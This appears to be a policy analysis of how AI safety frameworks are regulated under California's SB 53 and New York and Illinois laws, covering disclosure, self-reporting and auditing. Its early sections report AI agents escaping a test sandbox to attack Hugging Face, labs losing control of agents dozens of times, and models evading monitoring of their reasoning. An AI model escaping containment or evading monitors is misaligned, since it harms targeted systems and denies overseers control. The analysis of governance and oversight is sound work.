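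Several safety specialists argued that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a model is "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

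Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the model had crossed the threshold, since it had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he also saw that OpenAI could argue the flaws were not serious enough to show that the model could exploit flaws of all severity levels. For example, they might not have given an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

This doubt affects only the first part of the definition. The second part has no severity test, though people could argue about whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether this was a new kind of attack. Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models had met the definition. OpenAI did not answer, and said only that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

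OpenAI's legally binding framework describes the top cyber tier in nearly the same words but does not explicitly promise to halt development there. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and lets the company approve continued development and internal use when it judges the risk acceptable. If the critics were right about the model, OpenAI may have broken its voluntary promise without breaking the one that California can enforce.

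SB 53's incident-reporting rules did not help either. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's report that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, though OpenAI revealed it anyway.

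A month later OpenAI, which had once fought SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, had earlier written a broader bill that the governor vetoed. Wiener called SB 53's failure to cover the attack a mistake, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. By then OpenAI was also rewriting its own safety rules, according to Constantin.

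### Three releases without risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, when it previewed GPT-5.6 in June, released the full model in July and released GPT-6 Astra in September. This complaint was about the new legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which has risk tiers from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any category for the three releases, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). If a court treated each release as one violation and imposed the maximum penalty, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

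The group was most concerned about loss of control. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for that risk, even though its models had just escaped from a test. OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance, that it published its findings in system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its work.

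The document's wording gives OpenAI a better defence than its spokesperson offered. It commits the company to using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. It also describes the manipulation tiers as exploratory, along with all the loss-of-control tiers except those for AI self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI had also published relevant findings about Astra. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when testers told them to try, but were less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

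This defence is stronger for some categories than others. OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, a level defined almost identically to its top cyber tier, so it is hard to see why naming the tier would have been impracticable. Readers have to guess Astra's tier for loss of control, because the second tier requires a model to evade detection reliably across a variety of tests, and OpenAI's findings on monitoring may or may not meet that requirement.

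The Midas Project also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the tiers. SB 53 requires developers to summarise the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, including the results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under the Frontier Governance Framework, it should have summarised the result somewhere. If it didn't assess this risk, it would need to show that its framework allowed it to skip the assessment. OpenAI may be able to show this, but outsiders can't tell from its general assurance of compliance.

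### What the attorney general has done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 in any of these disputes. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

Bonta responded more strongly to the attack on Hugging Face, opening a formal investigation and, at the end of September, serving OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company.

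California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint, as quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

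OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, which gives his objection some support. No court has ruled on the allegations.

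The suit's two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Bonta seeks a small penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. But he also asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not offer.

An SB 53 case over the attack would have been difficult. OpenAI's legal framework lists running models in a sandbox, with restricted outgoing connections, among its security measures. OpenAI did use a sandbox, but the models got out, so the state would have had to prove that the company had promised more than a reasonable attempt at containment. Under the older laws, Bonta can argue that the testing was unfair and dangerous regardless of what the framework promised, and OpenAI can't amend those laws by publishing a new document. The disadvantage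 is delay, since he sued four months after the attack and a court order will take longer still.

### Regulating through a company's own plan

Many governments regulate companies through plans that the companies write themselves. In a 2003 article, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this management-based regulation. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter, or a result, such as a maximum failure rate. Under management-based regulation, it instead requires a company to study its own risks and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this suits industries where companies differ too much for a single technical rule and where the regulator can't easily measure the result.

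Both conditions describe frontier AI fairly well. Ziosi and co-authors add that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, has likewise argued that the law is stronger for not being prescriptive, because the technology changes so quickly.

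Coglianese and Lazer also recognised the main danger, that a company may plan only as carefully as its own interests require. The regulator has to decide how much detail to demand in a plan, whether to approve it, and how to make sure the company carries it out. In one of their examples, Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't make them carry out the plan. California does almost the opposite with AI, requiring a developer to carry out its plan but setting few requirements for how good the plan has to be.

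Under SB 53, an AI developer largely chooses its own safety standard as well as how to meet it. An American seafood processor chooses only how to meet the standard. It writes a plan that identifies the points at which its fish could become contaminated and sets limits and checks for each. It can revise the plan as its methods change, but the plan can't permit it to sell contaminated fish, because a separate law forbids that.

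Lawmakers wouldn't have to write that standard themselves. Gallagher compares AI with accounting, where an expert private body writes the rules for American companies under SEC supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses and oversees competing private regulators that work out how to achieve them. In either system, a developer could still argue for a different method, but it would have to persuade someone outside the company.

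### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have followed California on this point. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further, barring developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

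Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds an annual independent audit of whether a large developer is following its framework. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists a 30-day limit for material updates, as in California. The audit should make secret departures harder, but it won't stop a developer from weakening its framework before the auditor arrives, and a company with an undemanding framework should pass easily.

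In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the state laws into federal law, a plan that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes as "reverse federalism". If Congress copied only the framework rules from those laws, developers nationwide would be bound to documents they could rewrite. By early December members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would give the government more power than those rules would, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none has become law.

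| Law or proposal | Status | Limits on safeguards that a developer can't rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None in the amended version |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Ban on false statements from January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | None, though an outside auditor checks compliance |
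| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | No binding safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | The government would have to approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | The government could block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow |

All three state laws contain some duties that a developer can't amend, such as reporting serious incidents and telling the truth about compliance. These duties govern what a company reports and don't regulate how well it protects people.

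The MONITOR Act would make the most difference to a developer that wanted to deviate. The developer could still rewrite its framework at any time, but it would then have to convince a regulator that a model with weaker safeguards was fit for release, much as Boeing had to convince the FAA.

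## Whether publicity makes up for a missing safeguard

State laws such as California's SB 53 let a developer weaken its safety framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it, so any remaining protection has to come from the publicity. Researchers have measured the effect of publicity on water suppliers, mines and restaurants, and in several cases publicity seems to have made them safer. But those businesses still had to meet official standards, and the people who reacted to the disclosures had more power over them than the public has over an AI developer.

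### What a company weighs before it deviates

If readers of a notice react in a way that costs the company money or causes it trouble, the company may restore the missing safeguard. It may also foresee the reaction and never remove the safeguard, keeping people protected from the start.

Suppose a company cares only about its own costs and honestly discloses any deviation. It will comply if

C < p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

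Here C is the cost of complying, each L is what the company would lose if a particular group reacted to the deviation, and each p is the chance that the group reacts.

A hypothetical developer has a new model that is ready except for one safeguard, which needs eight more weeks of work. Each week of delay would cost $25 million, so C is $200 million. The developer could instead release the model now and disclose that the safeguard is missing.

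| Reaction | Chance | Loss to the developer | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers leave | 20% | $300 million | $60 million |
| A regulator restricts the model | 5% | $400 million | $20 million |
| Staff resign or investors demand better terms | 10% | $150 million | $15 million |
| Total | | | $95 million |

The developer releases the model because $95 million is less than $200 million. If the regulator had a 40 per cent chance of acting, the total would rise to $235 million and the developer would wait. A fine of $1 million, the most SB 53 allows for a violation, would change neither decision.

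The formula does not include the harm to the public. That harm affects the decision only if someone makes the company pay for it or the managers care about it for its own sake, as many probably do.

### Why silence might not help

A company might prefer not to mention a missing safeguard, but in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published theories of why silence might not work. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) summarises their prediction that if someone could credibly disclose bad news and doesn't, others will treat the silence as an admission.

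Suppose four developers have filters that stop 90, 70, 50 and 30 of every 100 dangerous requests. Buyers prefer safer models but know a developer's figure only if the developer publishes proof. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each filter stops the average, 60. The developers at 90 and 70 gain by publishing, so they do. Buyers then know that the two silent developers are at 50 and 30, and assume 40 for each. That gives the developer at 50 a reason to publish too. Only the developer at 30 stays silent, and buyers can infer that its filter is the weakest.

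In this example, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing. But Jin and Leslie point out in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that the argument works only if buyers can verify the information at no cost. If they can't, the developer at 30 can claim to be at 90. Buyers also have to notice when a developer is silent and draw the right conclusion. If they kept assuming 60 for any silent developer, the ones at 50 and 30 would never publish.

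*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which players who held private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who withheld bad news had correctly predicted this lack of suspicion.

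Readers of a system card are in a worse position than the players, who knew what kind of information was missing. A reader may not know which safeguards a developer normally uses, and so may not notice that the card leaves one out. If the developer describes its safeguards as "robust", the reader can't check this without testing the model. A legal duty to disclose addresses omissions but does not make vague claims easier to verify.

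### Water suppliers and mines

Some of the best evidence that publicity improves compliance comes from tap water. In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to give customers an annual report listing contaminant levels and any violations of drinking water rules. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examines 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It estimates that having to mail the report directly to customers led the larger utilities to cut their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and their more severe health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

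Complaints, political pressure or embarrassment seem more likely explanations than fear of losing sales, because households can rarely change their water supplier. If so, publicity can help people who cannot opt out, at least when the company is local and its customers know whom to blame.

Mines offer a cleaner test because the information was already public. Since 2000, the mine safety regulator had published safety citations and findings of imminent danger on its website, usually within a day of an inspection, but few people visited the site. After a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety citations in their financial reports. Owners also had to file a notice within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

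*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 affected companies to those owned by other companies, before and after the change. In the affected mines, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the other mines. But productivity also fell in the affected coal mines, adding labour costs equal to about 0.9 per cent of revenue.

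Public anger after the disaster might have affected the registered companies more than the others. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine. They found that the two groups responded to it in the same way.

Investors' reactions may explain part of the effect. When a company filed a notice of imminent danger, its shares lost 0.41 per cent of their value on average, or $41 million for a company worth $10 billion. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Miners could therefore benefit from the disclosure without reading a financial report.

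This suggests that where a company discloses a deviation matters, not just whether it does. A paragraph deep in a system card is public, but few people may read it, just as few visit the regulator's website. The same paragraph in a report to investors might get a stronger reaction.

### Restaurant grades

In January 1998, two months after a television report on dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored the restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results. Jin and Leslie found that scores rose by about 5 per cent after the change. A restaurant's score had previously made no difference to its revenue, but now an A brought in about 5 per cent more than a B.

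They also reported that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 per cent, a result that became one of the most influential in the study of disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61 per cent of the debates they identified.

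Ho and colleagues found that the result disappeared when they used better data. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before Los Angeles introduced the grades. Jin and Leslie had data only from 1995 to 1999, which showed the fall in cases but not the 1994 peak. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect".

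In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. But they accepted that the fall did not differ significantly from that in the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread there. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find such a spread implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and the drop appeared everywhere within the first three months, before inspectors could have visited most restaurants. Much of the outbreak seems to have come from one large egg ranch.

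Handan-Nader and Ho make the stronger case. The findings on scores and revenue still stand, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them, but higher scores need not mean safer food, since inspectors may become more generous when a grade affects a restaurant's income. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58 to 83 per cent by 2003, and describes grade inflation in San Diego. However, Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began.

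Water suppliers, mines and restaurants all had to meet official standards throughout these studies. Officials inspected the mines and restaurants, and could fine or close a mine. The researchers therefore measured the effect of adding publicity to a requirement. They did not test what would happen if a utility could lawfully exceed a contaminant limit as long as it told its customers.

### Advisers who gave a warning

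Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers with a conflict of interest, such as a broker who earns more by selling a particular share. According to Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, the researchers recruited 147 students and asked some to estimate the value of coins in a jar, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students examined the jar closely and gave them advice.

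The estimators earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more if the estimate was accurate, but others earned more if it was too high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers had this conflict of interest learned about it. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
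| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated much more when they knew the estimator would see a warning. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate came close to the true value only because students tended to guess too low. Individual guesses were further off.

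Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel free to mislead someone who has been warned. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated house prices from much better information. Advisers with a conflict of interest again exaggerated more when it was disclosed, suggesting $255,394 on average, compared with $236,137 when it was hidden.

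These advisers could not get rid of their conflict, but in a similar experiment by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63 per cent accepted the conflict, but only 33 per cent did when they would have to disclose it. Clients got better advice and earned more money when disclosure was required. In another experiment, 39 per cent of advisers accepted the conflict when there was no disclosure, 23 per cent when they could decide whether to disclose, and 16 per cent when disclosure was compulsory.

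An AI developer that could install a missing filter is more like the advisers who had a choice, so having to disclose the filter's absence might persuade the developer to install it. But a developer that believes competition leaves it no choice may feel, like the first group, that a warning is enough. The experiments can only suggest this, since guessing the value of coins is very different from releasing a model. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, also warn against relying on the favourable experiments. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

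### The general case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that governments should largely give up on disclosure. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) argues that it fails to improve people's decisions and often harms the people it should help. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of their later book, states that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

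Their main argument is that most people don't want to study every decision they make, and reasonably skip most of what companies send them. *TMI?*, a review of the book (Bubb, 2015), cites their count of 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical American mortgage signing. Each new document takes attention away from the others. They argue that shorter documents don't solve the problem, because the choice itself is still complicated. They also think disclosure is politically convenient, since it lets lawmakers appear to act without doing anything harder.

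Bubb accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion. He argues that a warning can influence people without teaching them anything, and that some simple scores may be useful. He would therefore test each kind of disclosure and keep those that work. Eric Orts, a professor of business ethics, defends disclosure more strongly in *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review. He points to energy labels, fuel economy figures and company accounts, and adds that having to report something can lead a firm to examine its own conduct.

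The critics are most persuasive about consumers facing an unfamiliar choice. But when an AI developer gives notice that it has dropped a safeguard, a few specialists could read the notice on everyone's behalf, as fund managers did for miners. The critics' political point applies more directly to AI, because a legislature that requires developers to publish their deviations can claim to have regulated them while letting the companies decide how much protection to provide.

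### Reactions to AI developers

Comparable measurements for AI developers are hard to find. Christensen and colleagues could compare thousands of inspections at mines that were subject to the rule and mines that were not. There are only a few frontier developers, and they often disclose a weakness in the same document that announces a better model, so it's hard to tell which news caused any reaction from customers or investors.

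There is little evidence from regulators either, since California does not appear to have sought any penalties under SB 53. Developers therefore have little reason so far to expect a strong reaction if they disclose a deviation.

### When customers are not the people at risk

Diners who see a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window can protect themselves by eating elsewhere. But a dangerous AI model mainly threatens people who have never used it, and the developer's customers may have little reason to object on their behalf.

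The invented developer described earlier could save $200 million by releasing its model eight weeks early. Suppose the missing safeguard adds a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, five times what the developer would save. But if its customers would suffer only one-thousandth of the damage, their share of the expected harm is $1 million. Customers thinking only of themselves would have very little reason to leave, even if they understood the notice perfectly, and they might gain far more than $1 million from getting the model early.

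Customers may care about strangers, and other people can act for those at risk. But the mine owners' investors had financial reasons to care about miners, since a serious citation could lead to a fine or a closure. If the law lets an AI developer drop a safeguard after publishing its reasons, investors learn from the notice that no penalty is coming. They may reasonably react less to a permitted deviation than to an equally dangerous violation.

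### When a rival takes the notice as permission

Publicity can also weaken the pressure on the next company to comply. Suppose the regulator has a 40 per cent chance of acting, so each developer expects a deviation to cost it $235 million. A rival for which waiting would cost $250 million publicly deviates first. The invented developer's customers now have fewer careful suppliers to move to, so its expected loss from customers leaving falls from $60 million to $15 million. This lowers its total expected cost of deviating to $190 million, which is less than the $200 million that waiting would cost, so it deviates too.

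The rival's notice might also give the developer the evidence it needs to use an exception in its own framework, such as OpenAI's clause on competitors without comparable safeguards. If nobody reacts to the notice, other developers will learn that they have less to fear from deviating than they thought.

When a company discloses a deliberate deviation, its competitors may use it as an excuse to deviate too. Disclosure can have the opposite effect when the deviation was a mistake, as with Anthropic's missing biological filters, because it shows competitors a problem to fix in their own safeguards.

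### When correction comes too late

A company can correct some harms after the fact, but not others. If it overcharges its customers by $1 million a day and public pressure stops it after 30 days, it can refund the $30 million. But it can't take back instructions for a biological weapon once people have them.

Suppose that a model is in use for 90 days and that, without a filter, there is a 0.1 per cent chance each day that someone gets usable help with such a weapon from it. A filter that stops nineteen of every twenty dangerous requests cuts the daily chance to 0.005 per cent.

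| What happens | Chance that someone gets usable help within 90 days |
|---|---|
| The filter is there throughout | 0.4% |
| The company discloses the gap on release, and public pressure makes it add the filter after 30 days | 3.2% |
| Nobody learns of the gap, and the company never adds the filter | 8.6% |
| The company discloses the gap, the news attracts attackers and triples the daily chance, and it adds the filter after 30 days | 8.9% |
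| The company announces its plan 30 days before release, and a regulator makes it add the filter first | 0.4% |

In the second row, publicity works as its supporters hope and removes more than 60 per cent of the risk from leaving the gap open. But people still face about seven times the risk they would under compliance. The company would have to add the filter within about five days to keep the risk to about double. Water suppliers report once a year, and Los Angeles inspected each restaurant about twice a year. That pace suits a business that will make the same choices again next year, but it is too slow for a model in use for 90 days.

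If disclosing a missing safeguard attracts attackers, people can be slightly worse off than if the company had kept the gap secret. The company could reduce that danger by giving the regulator full details and telling the public only that a safeguard is missing, though outsiders would then find it harder to judge the decision.

Anthropic had already fixed the problem by the time it disclosed that the filters were missing. Readers could press the company to do better in future, but they could no longer reduce the risk from the contractors who had used the unfiltered models.

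In the table, only advance notice brings the risk back to 0.4 per cent, because the reaction comes before anyone can use the model. That would require a regulator that could assess the plan within 30 days and stop the release. Customers and investors would probably not react strongly enough in that time, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

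## Checking that deviations are disclosed, and disclosed truthfully

Regulators, customers and investors can react only to deviations they hear about, so someone has to look for unreported ones, as ICAO's auditors do with states.

### When it pays to confess

Suppose a company has already broken a rule and cares only about money. It will report itself if

r < p × s

Here r is the penalty after reporting, s is the penalty if the authorities find the violation themselves, and p is the chance that they do. The condition follows from a model by the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. Their 1994 paper, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identifies two advantages of rewarding people who come forward. The authority doesn't have to spend money detecting them, and they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

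SB 53 gives a company that reports itself no discount from the $1 million maximum penalty. The attorney general might be lenient, but a company can't count on it. The table shows how large a discount a company facing the maximum would need.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty for staying silent | Discount needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | More than 99% |
| 5% | $50,000 | More than 95% |
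| 20% | $200,000 | More than 80% |
| 50% | $500,000 | More than 50% |
| 90% | $900,000 | More than 10% |

If the company also lies about its compliance, it risks a second penalty, which could double the amounts in the middle column.

When detection is rare, the state has to forgive nearly the whole fine to get a report. The discount may still be worth offering, because the state learns about the deviation and can press the company to correct it. But it doesn't discourage the company from deviating in the first place. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to deter the invented developer that would save $200 million by releasing its model eight weeks early.

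Bad publicity can matter more than the fine. That developer expected to lose $95 million from the reactions of customers, regulators, staff and investors. If it would lose the same amount whether it confessed or was exposed, and the chance of exposure was 20 per cent, silence would cost it about $19 million on average. Confessing would cost $95 million even with no fine. Reporting would be cheaper only if exposure after a cover-up cost about five times as much as an admission.

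A regulator can reduce this problem by accepting reports in confidence, though the public then doesn't learn of the deviation.

### Lower penalties for airlines and polluters

Two American agencies offer leniency to companies that report their own violations. The FAA has done so for airlines and other certificate holders since the early 1990s, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its audit policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000.

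| | FAA's voluntary disclosure programme | EPA's audit policy |
|---|---|---|
| When to report | Promptly, and before the FAA learns of the violation | Within 21 days of discovery, and before the EPA or someone suing the company would probably have found it |
| What to fix | Stop the violation at once and carry out a lasting fix that the FAA accepts | Correct the violation, usually within 60 days, and prevent a recurrence |
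| What doesn't qualify | Deliberate violations, and those that cast doubt on the company's fitness to hold its certificate | Repeat violations, serious actual harm, possible imminent and substantial danger, and violations found through monitoring that the law already requires |
| Reward | A letter of correction instead of a fine | No penalty for the seriousness of the violation, or a 75 per cent cut if the company did not find it through systematic checks |

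The EPA can still make a company pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule, so confessing does not make the violation profitable. The FAA protects submitted reports from public release.

Leniency works only if officials enforce its conditions. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. It should have grounded them at once, but it kept flying them for about another week, on 1,451 flights. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. Several of the aircraft had cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

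In 2008 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA office overseeing Southwest Airlines had become too close to the airline. The office had repeatedly accepted Southwest's disclosures without checking that the airline had fixed the underlying problem. The inspector general recommended that a second supervisor review each disclosure before the FAA closed the case. The failures of one office don't prove that the whole disclosure programme fails. The FAA may learn of many faults through disclosures that its inspectors would have missed, but the violations that airlines don't disclose are hard to count.

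Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico reported in 2004 that the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's policy were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself, and often concerned paperwork. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that companies were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. The formula predicts this, since an inspection makes detection seem more likely. In a later study, Toffel and Short found that companies improved their compliance and environmental performance after disclosing violations, though those willing to disclose may have been more conscientious from the start.

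An AI regulator would have to decide whether to copy the EPA's exclusion for serious danger. With that exclusion, a developer that had run a model without its biological-weapons filter might not qualify for leniency, so it would have little reason to report the kind of gap the public most needs the regulator to know about. But forgiving such gaps would be hard to defend. It may be better to require developers to report serious gaps and to punish concealment far more heavily than the gap itself, which would raise s without reducing r to zero.

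### A proposal for auditing AI developers

Higher penalties do little if nobody is likely to find the violation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims and compare their practices with their own policies, the law and industry practice. Some co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business from such audits, but the proposal is specific enough to judge on its merits.

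Brundage and colleagues set out four assurance levels, based on how much an auditor can conclude without trusting the company. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

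Depending on the level, auditors might inspect the model's internal workings, the training process, how the company allocates computing power and records of decisions, and interview staff. To protect secrets, a few of the auditors might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Anthropic's missing biological filters show why access matters. An auditor who tested only the public version of Claude would have found the filters working, because the gap was on the contractor platforms. Checking flagged conversations would not have helped, because the software setting that turned off the filters also turned off the flagging. The auditor would have needed a list of every route to the models and permission to send test requests through each.

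Auditors are also more likely to catch a gap if they test often. If a safeguard is off for 30 days in a year, an auditor who tests it on one randomly chosen day has about an 8 per cent chance of catching the gap. Monthly tests would almost certainly catch it. The proposal therefore combines periodic deep audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically if the assumptions behind them stopped being true.

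Researchers who try to defeat a model's safeguards may break its terms of use or risk a lawsuit, even if they only want to report what they find. The proposal would give them a narrow safe harbour, meaning legal protection for good-faith research and auditing, but only if they followed established good practice.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Before Illinois enacted its law, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer was following its own framework. Illinois will require an annual outside audit starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

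The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the Act's rules on frameworks, disclosure and audits, explain it and the reason for it, and assess the developer's internal controls. Those rules require the developer to follow its published framework, so the auditor should report any safeguard that the developer promised there but did not provide.

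This gives Illinois a regular account of deviations by someone other than the company, which California lacks. But the audit happens only once a year, and the developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish it. A developer could drop a safeguard soon after one audit and replace the model before the next. The auditor might still find the lapse in the records, but too late to restore the safeguard.

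State officials also see less than the auditor. The developer sends them the redacted report, and the Act allows the same redactions even when they ask for access. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

### A review of procedure

Anthropic already promises to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its voluntary policy. Under the policy, this review covers procedural compliance and "not substantive outcomes".

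A reviewer could therefore check whether Anthropic published its risk reports on time, whether the right executives approved them and whether the board received its updates. These checks could catch a lapse like the late evaluation that Anthropic admitted in 2024. But the company could pass them with a filter that doesn't work, as long as it followed every reporting step. During the eleven months when the contractor platforms had no biological filters, a reviewer checking only procedure might have found nothing wrong.

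### Employees who know about a deviation

Employees may notice a missing safeguard months before an auditor arrives. At Anthropic, they can report possible violations of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If a report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect whoever made the report from retaliation and update the board every quarter.

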